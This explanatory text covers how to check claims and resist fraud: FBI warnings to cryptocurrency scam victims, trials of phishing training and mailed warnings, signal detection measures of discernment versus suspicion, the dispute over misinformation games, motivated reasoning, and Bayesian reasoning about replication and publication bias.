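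Useful checks involve a person or source that the fraudster did not introduce. Before investing, a person can look the firm up on the financial regulator's own website and describe the whole arrangement to a bank or a friend. In a romance fraud, a reverse image search may show that the photographs belong to someone else. Language models have made these frauds cheaper to run because scammers can use them to hold thousands of different conversations at once.

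Many victims keep believing a scam until someone outside it intervenes. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI looks for people caught in ongoing cryptocurrency frauds and warns them. It notified 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% of them did not know they were being defrauded. One was about to sell a house to invest $500,000.

The FBI estimates that these warnings saved the victims about $226 million that year, or roughly $60,000 each. The estimate depends on a guess about how much the victims would otherwise have sent, and there was no comparison group.

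Criminals also imitate efforts to help scam victims. In 2025, the FBI warned that scammers were posing as its complaint centre. Others contact people who have lost money and offer to recover it for a fee. Anyone who gets an unexpected call claiming to be from the FBI should hang up and ring an FBI office at a number they have looked up themselves.

### Do warnings and training work?

*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* gives some idea of how many people an ordinary scam might deceive. In this experiment, researchers posed as a fictitious government agency and contacted older adults about a possible breach of their retirement benefit accounts. Of those contacted, 68.5% did not respond, and 15.1% responded but seemed wary and gave no information. The other 16.4% responded without scepticism, and nearly three-quarters of them provided personal information.

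Awareness of scams was one of the factors associated with people's vulnerability. This does not show that teaching people about scams protects them, because those who already know about them may differ in other ways. To test whether teaching helps, researchers have to warn or train some people and not others.

One such experiment, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), involved more than 14,000 employees at one company, according to *A Serious Game for Simulating Cyberattacks to Teach Cybersecurity* (2023). The researchers sent employees fake phishing emails. Half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for one, and the other half did not. The training did not help. In the group that received it, 801 people (roughly 11%) fell for two or more of the emails, compared with 647 (roughly 9%) in the other group.

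The training may even have done harm. The researchers suggest that some employees misread the page as meaning the company had just protected them from a real attack, or that some trusted its security systems too much. Reading the page was voluntary, so compulsory training might work better. Letting employees report suspicious emails did help the company, because one person's report can protect colleagues who would have been fooled.

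Mailed warnings had a small effect in a trial with people who had already sent money to mail scammers. *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* (Langton, Preble and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, which was run with the US Postal Inspection Service, an agency that intercepts payments on their way to scammers. The researchers randomly assigned the senders' addresses to receive nothing, a single warning letter, or the letter followed by a brochure and four more mailings. They counted how many addresses sent another payment to a scammer.

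| What the address received | Addresses | Sent another payment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 766 | 28.6% |
| One letter | 763 | 26.2% |
| A letter and further mailings | 724 | 23.5% |

The difference for the single letter was small enough to be due to chance. The further mailings reduced the share of households that paid by about five percentage points, or one household in 20. *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports that a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the mailings had no effect. The true reduction could plausibly be from less than one point to more than nine.

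The trial lasted only about four months, and the group that got several mailings was still receiving them for part of that time. The result may therefore reflect frequent reminders more than lasting learning. The researchers tracked only payments by post, so they could not tell whether people lost money to scammers in other ways.

Even a modest effect could matter, because victims often pay repeatedly. Langton and colleagues also analysed records that investigators seized from four mail fraud schemes with nearly 1.4 million victims. About 62% of the victims paid more than once, and the 9% who paid more than 20 times supplied 62% of the money. The average gap between payments fell from 201 days between the first and second to 20 days once a victim had paid more than 20 times. Scammers sell one another lists of people who have paid, so each payment tends to bring more letters.

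In a later survey, 20 people who had received the Postal Inspection Service's warning letter said they had worried it was fake. That was a sensible reaction to an unexpected letter about money, and they could have found out by looking up the service's number and calling it.

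## How far to revise, and the danger of doubting too much

Some checks settle a claim, as a call to Del Mastro's daughter would have settled the kidnapping. Most leave some doubt, so they should end in a new credence rather than a verdict of "debunked" or "confirmed". Suppose a man checks a story, ends with a credence of 0.3, and remembers the story as debunked. If an independent report with a likelihood ratio of 19 later supports it, his credence should rise to 0.89, but he will probably ignore the report because he thinks the matter is settled. The label "confirmed" causes the opposite mistake. Someone who files ten unrelated claims as confirmed, each with a credence of 0.9, has only a 35% chance of being right about all ten.

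### Telling discernment from suspicion

People can revise too far and believe false claims, or revise too little and reject true ones. They can easily avoid one error by committing the other. For example, someone who believes nothing never falls for a hoax. Researchers therefore have to count both errors to find out whether people judge claims well.

Researchers often study how people judge whether stories are true using signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, where an operator has to decide whether a faint mark on the screen is an aircraft. The theory assumes that a reader gets an impression of how true a story seems, and calls it true if the impression is strong enough. A reader with good discernment gets stronger impressions from true stories than from false ones. A suspicious reader needs a stronger impression before calling any story true.

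Let *H* be the share of true stories that a reader calls true, and *F* the share of false stories that they call true. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, give the usual formulas:

discernment = z(H) − z(F)

suspicion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Some invented figures show how a warning about fake news could change a reader's suspicion without changing their discernment.

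| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True stories believed | 70% | 52% |
| False stories believed | 30% | 16% |
| Discernment | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Suspicion | 0 | 0.47 |

The warning nearly halved belief in false stories, but it also made readers reject more true ones. Suppose that 950 of the next 1,000 stories a reader sees are true. Before the warning, the reader would have rejected 285 true stories and believed 15 false ones, making 300 mistakes. Afterwards, the reader would reject 456 true stories and believe 8 false ones, making 464. In a spam folder where 800 of 1,000 messages were false, the same change would reduce mistakes from 300 to 224. How much suspicion is useful therefore depends on how common falsehoods are and, as with the car owner's threshold for selling, on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

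*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* uses the theory to separate three reasons people believe false claims. They may be unable to tell true from false, accept claims too readily in general, or accept claims too readily when those claims suit their own side. More suspicion helps only with the second problem. People who can't tell true from false need knowledge or better ways to check claims, and people who favour their own side need to apply the same standard to both sides.

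### Are people too gullible or too suspicious?

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries judged the accuracy of true and false news. People rated the true news as more accurate in 298 of 303 comparisons, and the overall difference was large, at 1.12 standard deviations. They also tended to doubt true news slightly more than they believed false news, by 0.32 standard deviations. In the studies with individual ratings, 80% of people rated true news as more accurate on average, and 59% doubted true news more than they believed false news.

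Nearly all the false stories came from fact-checking websites, and the participants knew they were being asked to judge accuracy. For three of the papers, researchers collected headlines as news outlets published them and had people rate them soon afterwards. The 10,170 Americans in those studies were worse at telling true headlines from false ones and leaned towards belief. So people may be too suspicious when tested with known falsehoods, but not suspicious enough of new ones. A surprising claim on the day it appears is more like the fresh headlines.

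Politics affected suspicion much more than discernment. People leaned towards doubting stories that suited the other side by 0.58 standard deviations, whether the stories were true or false, but showed no clear lean either way on stories that suited their own. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* reports a similar result for statements by politicians, where agreeing with a statement's politics had an effect of about 0.66 on overall belief and about 0.08 on discernment. People therefore told true claims from false ones about equally well for both sides, but believed fewer of their opponents' claims, both true and false.

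### When warnings make people doubt the truth

In 2022, researchers showed 6,127 adults in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong imitation Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, with two versions of each. In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in false claims, by 0.14 to 0.37 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Four of the six also lowered belief in true claims, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. Only the fact-checks clearly improved Americans' ability to tell true claims from false ones. Results in Poland were similar but weaker for false claims, and none of the posts had a clear effect in Hong Kong. The effects in the United States had disappeared a week later.

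The fiercest dispute is about *Bad News*, an online game in which players spread misinformation to win followers and so learn six common tricks. Its designers compare it to a vaccine. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of this game and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19. It measured discernment as the chance that a player would rate a random true item above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its measure of suspicion runs from −1, for someone who calls everything true, to 1, for someone who calls everything false.

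| Group | Discernment, before and after | Suspicion, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, first online test (13,564 people) | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, later experiment (96 people) | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Comparison group for that experiment (102 people) | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| *Go Viral!* (151 people) | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| Comparison group for *Go Viral!* (235 people) | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

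Suspicion rose more than discernment in every group that played. The small gain in the first online test may not mean much, because the true headlines were major news that many players already knew, and the researchers had invented the false ones. People who played *Go Viral!* improved, but so did the comparison group.

Four teams separately repeated one of the *Bad News* experiments with more true items. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports that the game lowered belief in false tweets in all four repeats, and lowered belief in true tweets by the same or nearly the same amount. It also raises the possibility that players only used the rating scale differently after playing, without doubting the tweets more.

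One study of 1,002 people in India found that discernment improved substantially, by 0.45 standard deviations, after they played the bad news game. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it, so the later headlines may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave 150 Indian participants the same headlines but swapped the two sets for half of them. In their study, the game had no clear effect on discernment or suspicion. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 but could have missed a very small one.

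Supporters of the vaccine approach have replied with more data. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos both improved discernment without making people more suspicious. However, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which covers 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, found that media literacy training and vaccine-style lessons made people stricter but no more discerning.

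The two analyses cover different mixtures of lessons, which may explain part of their disagreement. The researchers also have positions to defend. Sander van der Linden, who worked on the first test of *Bad News*, is among Simchon's colleagues, and Higham helped write both the 2023 reanalysis and the 2025 test with Indian participants. It is still unclear whether these lessons improve discernment. In the analysis of 30 experiments, paying people for correct answers improved discernment without making them more suspicious. That suggests people can sometimes judge a claim but lack a reason to do it.

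### Harder questions for unwelcome evidence

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed that people ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" about one they don't. Almost any claim has some evidence for it and some against it, so people usually get the answer they hoped for with either question. Edwards and Smith (1996) treated it as already widely accepted that people examine arguments against their beliefs more closely than arguments that fit them, and tried to work out how this happens.

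Peter Ditto and David Lopez demonstrated this in 1992. They told people they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency, as Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* recounts, and had them put saliva on a test strip. They told some people that the strip would turn green if they were healthy, and others that it would turn green if they were ill. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People hoping for green waited longer before accepting the result. In another experiment, people turned over cards with information about a student. They kept searching if they liked the student, but if they disliked him they "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day", as quoted in Decision Science News.

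People in these experiments only had to choose when to stop looking for evidence, and didn't have to misread any of it. People make the same choice constantly outside the laboratory. *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* compares it to buying a house, where the buyer isn't given a list of exactly ten houses to consider.

Suppose a medical test is right 80% of the time, whether or not the person is ill. A reassuring result is then four times as likely if the person is healthy as if they are ill. Suppose someone accepts a reassuring result immediately, but after a worrying one takes the test again and believes the repeat. If healthy, they will end up reassured 96% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8). If ill, they will end up reassured 36% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2). Ending up reassured is therefore only about 2.7 times as likely if they are healthy (0.96 / 0.36). Repeating the test was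 sensible, but they should not have discarded the first result. If two such tests disagree and their errors are independent, the credence should return to where it was before either test.

### When extra scrutiny is reasonable

Some psychologists defend uneven scrutiny. The people whose strip stayed pale had probably felt well that morning and had good reason to think they were healthy, so the bad result was surprising as well as unwelcome. A careful person would check a surprising result more thoroughly even if they had no preference about the outcome. In the models Collins and colleagues tested, an unexpected claim should also lower trust in its source.

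The defence works only to the extent that the existing belief rests on evidence, as Anna's belief about vaccines does. It also doesn't cover people who treat poor evidence as good when it suits them, as participants in some experiments have done. A well-supported belief can justify slightly more trust in a source that agrees with it, but it doesn't make a badly designed study any better.

Even a justified doubt should count only once. In the earlier example of a claim with a prior of 0.01 and a source with a 0.9 chance of being reliable, a single calculation raised the credence to 0.16 and lowered trust in the source to 0.15 after the report. If the hearer first cuts the trust to 0.15 because the claim is unlikely, and then weighs the report using that lower figure, the credence rises only to 0.013. People make this mistake when they call a study unreliable because of its conclusion and then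 add that the conclusion was improbable anyway.

### Is it wrong not to believe?

The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford argued that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. Simion, in *Resistance to Evidence*, argues that people also have a duty to form and revise beliefs when evidence is easily available and nothing else they could know undermines it. Her main examples are people who refuse to believe that vaccines are safe or that the climate is changing.

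On Simion's view, a mind that fails to take in facts within its reach is malfunctioning, just as lungs are when they fail to take in oxygen from good air. Both can do their job only if they take something in.

Simion's argument identifies a fault that Bayes' rule doesn't cover. The rule describes how people should revise their credence after they have taken in some evidence. Someone who never reads a study has no new evidence to apply it to, so he can follow the rule perfectly and remain wrong. Simion objects similarly to philosophers who define a person's evidence by what the person already knows or what seems true to them, since people who resist evidence never take it in. She also denies that suspending judgment is always safe. Someone who remains undecided about vaccines may be making the same mistake as someone who says they are dangerous.

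How far this duty extends depends on what counts as easily available evidence. Nobody can look into every claim, and people are right to ignore most of what they see online. The duty is most plausible when someone has already taken a position, the evidence would take only a few minutes to find, and other people will suffer if the position is wrong. The duty also does not require Anna to accept the institute's article just because she has read it, since the large studies undermine it.

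A useful test for uneven standards is to ask whether the same evidence would be enough for the opposite claim. Suppose Wakefield's paper on twelve children had found no link between vaccines and autism. Anna would not have accepted that as proof that vaccines are safe, so she can call the paper weak without worrying that she is judging it only by its conclusion. She would have been alarmed if the large studies had found a link, so she should also take them seriously when they find none.

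How far to revise a belief is a question about the strength of the evidence, not the final credence. Anna could give two equally good studies the same likelihood ratio and still end up with different credences in their conclusions, because her priors for those conclusions were different.

In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had people with strong views on the death penalty read studies on both sides. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did not help. They became more even-handed when they asked themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

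### A surprising finding in a journal

Suppose a journal reports that students remember lectures better if they take notes in green ink. A reader who knows a little about memory might think that for every such idea that is true, 100 are false, which gives prior odds of 1 to 100. The study had a power of 0.8, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The researchers used the usual significance threshold of 0.05, which allows a 5% chance of a positive result if it is not. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.05, or 16:

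after one positive study: 16 / 100, a credence of 0.14

after an independent replication: 16 × 16 / 100 = 256 / 100, a credence of 0.72

If researchers test 10,100 ideas like this one, of which 100 are true, they will get positive results for 80 of the true ideas and 500 of the false ones, so 80 of the 580 positive results are correct. If they repeat all 580 studies, 64 of the true ideas and 25 of the false ones will pass again, so an idea that passes both times has a 0.72 probability (64 out of 89) of being true.

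A significance threshold of 0.05 means that about 5% of false ideas will pass the test. Many people would read it as a 95% chance that the finding is true, but that chance depends on how many of the ideas that pass are false, which the threshold doesn't measure. Ignoring the study because it is "only one study" is also a mistake, because it has made the claim about 14 times as probable as before.

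These figures assume that the researchers would have reported a negative result if they had got one. They may instead have tried several memory tests and reported the one that worked, or put a disappointing study in a drawer. John Ioannidis, a physician who studies research methods, included this in a well-known calculation in 2005. Let *u* be the share of would-be negative results that end up as positive ones. The chance of a positive report is then

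0.8 + 0.2u if the idea is true, and 0.05 + 0.95u if it is false.

If *u* is 0.1, these are 0.82 and 0.145, and the likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 5.7.

| Share of negative results that become positive | Credence after one study | After a replication with the same bias | After an unbiased replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

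A little bias does a lot of damage here because false ideas are so common, and bias gives each one another chance to pass. The last column shows why it matters who repeats the study and how. Researchers who publish their plan before collecting data can't easily choose the analysis that worked. The figures in the last two columns hold only if the two studies don't share a fault, such as a memory test whose questions are easier to read in green.

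A failed replication should lower the reader's credence, but not to 0. With a power of 0.8, an unbiased study fails 20% of the time if the effect is real and 95% of the time if it isn't, so a failure multiplies the odds that the effect is real by about 0.21. This lowers the credence from 0.14 after one success to 0.03, which is still three times the prior. If the replication was so small that its power was only 0.2, its failure would multiply the odds by 0.84 and lower the credence only from 0.14 to 0.12. The reader may therefore learn very little from a headline that researchers "failed to replicate" a finding without knowing how large the new study was.

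Mixed results can also be stronger evidence than they look. If three of six unbiased studies are positive, the credence rises from 0.01 to 0.28, because six studies of a false idea would rarely produce three positive results. If the bias *u* is 0.3, however, studies of false ideas often produce positive results, and the same results lower the credence to 0.002.

### What happened when researchers repeated studies

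In 2015, a large group of psychologists called the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies. *Time for an Update*, by Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz, reports that of the 97 studies that had originally found significant results, only 36% did so again. In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from the prestigious journals *Nature* and *Science* and confirmed 13. Across all 21 repeats, the effects were on average about half as large as the originals.

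Biomedicine has the same problem as psychology. In 2025, a network of Brazilian laboratories reported on repeats of 47 biomedical experiments. Between 15% and 45% succeeded, depending on which of five definitions of success the researchers used.

A finding can be true even if a repeat fails, because the effect may be smaller than the first study suggested or the new researchers may have done something differently. But the success rate of repeats gives a rough idea of how much to trust a typical finding. If repeats confirm 80% of true findings and 5% of false ones, a success rate of 36% means that about 41% of the original findings were true. So a reader in 2015 who knew only that a psychology study had reported a significant result should have been about 40% confident that the finding was true.

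Surprising findings deserve less confidence. The Open Science Collaboration found that the more surprising an original result was, the less likely it was to replicate. The calculation for the green ink study leads us to expect this. If an idea had even prior odds and one unbiased study supported it, a repeat of the study would succeed about 76% of the time. With prior odds of 1 to 100, a repeat would succeed only about 15% of the time, even if the researchers were equally careful in both cases.

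Surprise can help even people without training judge whether a finding will hold up. In 2020, Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues gave 233 people with no background in social science short descriptions of 27 studies and asked which had replicated. The participants were right 59% of the time, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. Both rates are better than chance, but a reader who dismissed every finding that sounded odd would still reject many true ones.

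Schreiner and colleagues also tested how people revise their beliefs when studies disagree. They showed 297 people 20 hypotheses, such as that hungry people are more cooperative, each with 4 to 12 invented study results. People revised their beliefs more when there were more studies, as they should. But they gave extra weight to the latest study, even though the researchers had described all the studies as similarly good. People who thought they knew the subject well changed their minds less. That is reasonable if they already had better evidence, but the researchers had chosen hypotheses that nobody seemed to have studied.

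Schreiner and colleagues also cite research on advice, which finds that people usually move less towards other people's views than the evidence justifies. Suppose the evidence justifies raising a credence from 0.01 to 0.14. A reader who leaves it at 0.01, perhaps because the claim is probably false either way, would reach only 0.14 after a positive replication, instead of 0.72.

### Writing down a provisional belief

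People forget which claims they never verified, and they remember verdicts better than reasons. A short written record makes up for this. The entry for the green ink study could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Taking notes in green ink improves students' memory of a lecture |
| Credence before | 0.01, because nothing known about memory suggests that ink colour matters |
| Evidence | One positive study with a power of 0.8 and a plan published in advance |
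| Credence now | 0.14 |
| What would raise it | A positive replication by another laboratory, to 0.72 |
| What would lower it | A failed replication of the same size, to 0.03 |
| When to look again | In a year, or if someone repeats the study |

The claim should be specific enough that somebody could show it to be wrong. "Colour affects learning" would survive almost any result.

Before new evidence arrives, it is best to write down what would change the credence, because a standard set in advance is harder to adjust to suit the result. These predictions also help check the current credence. At a credence of 0.14, a replication has about a 15% chance of succeeding and an 85% chance of failing. Weighting the credence after a success (0.72) and after a failure (0.03) by those chances gives 0.15 × 0.72 + 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.14, which matches the starting credence. If someone expects further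 evidence will probably raise their credence and can't name any that would lower it, they should raise it now or admit that they are not prepared to change their mind.

After a year or two, the record also shows whether the person keeping it doubts too much or too little. Of the claims they gave a credence of about 0.7, roughly seven in ten should have turned out true. If nine in ten did, they were too cautious, and if only half did, they were too easily convinced. Ten claims are too few to judge by, because even if a credence of 0.7 was right for each, nine or more would turn out true about 15% of the time.
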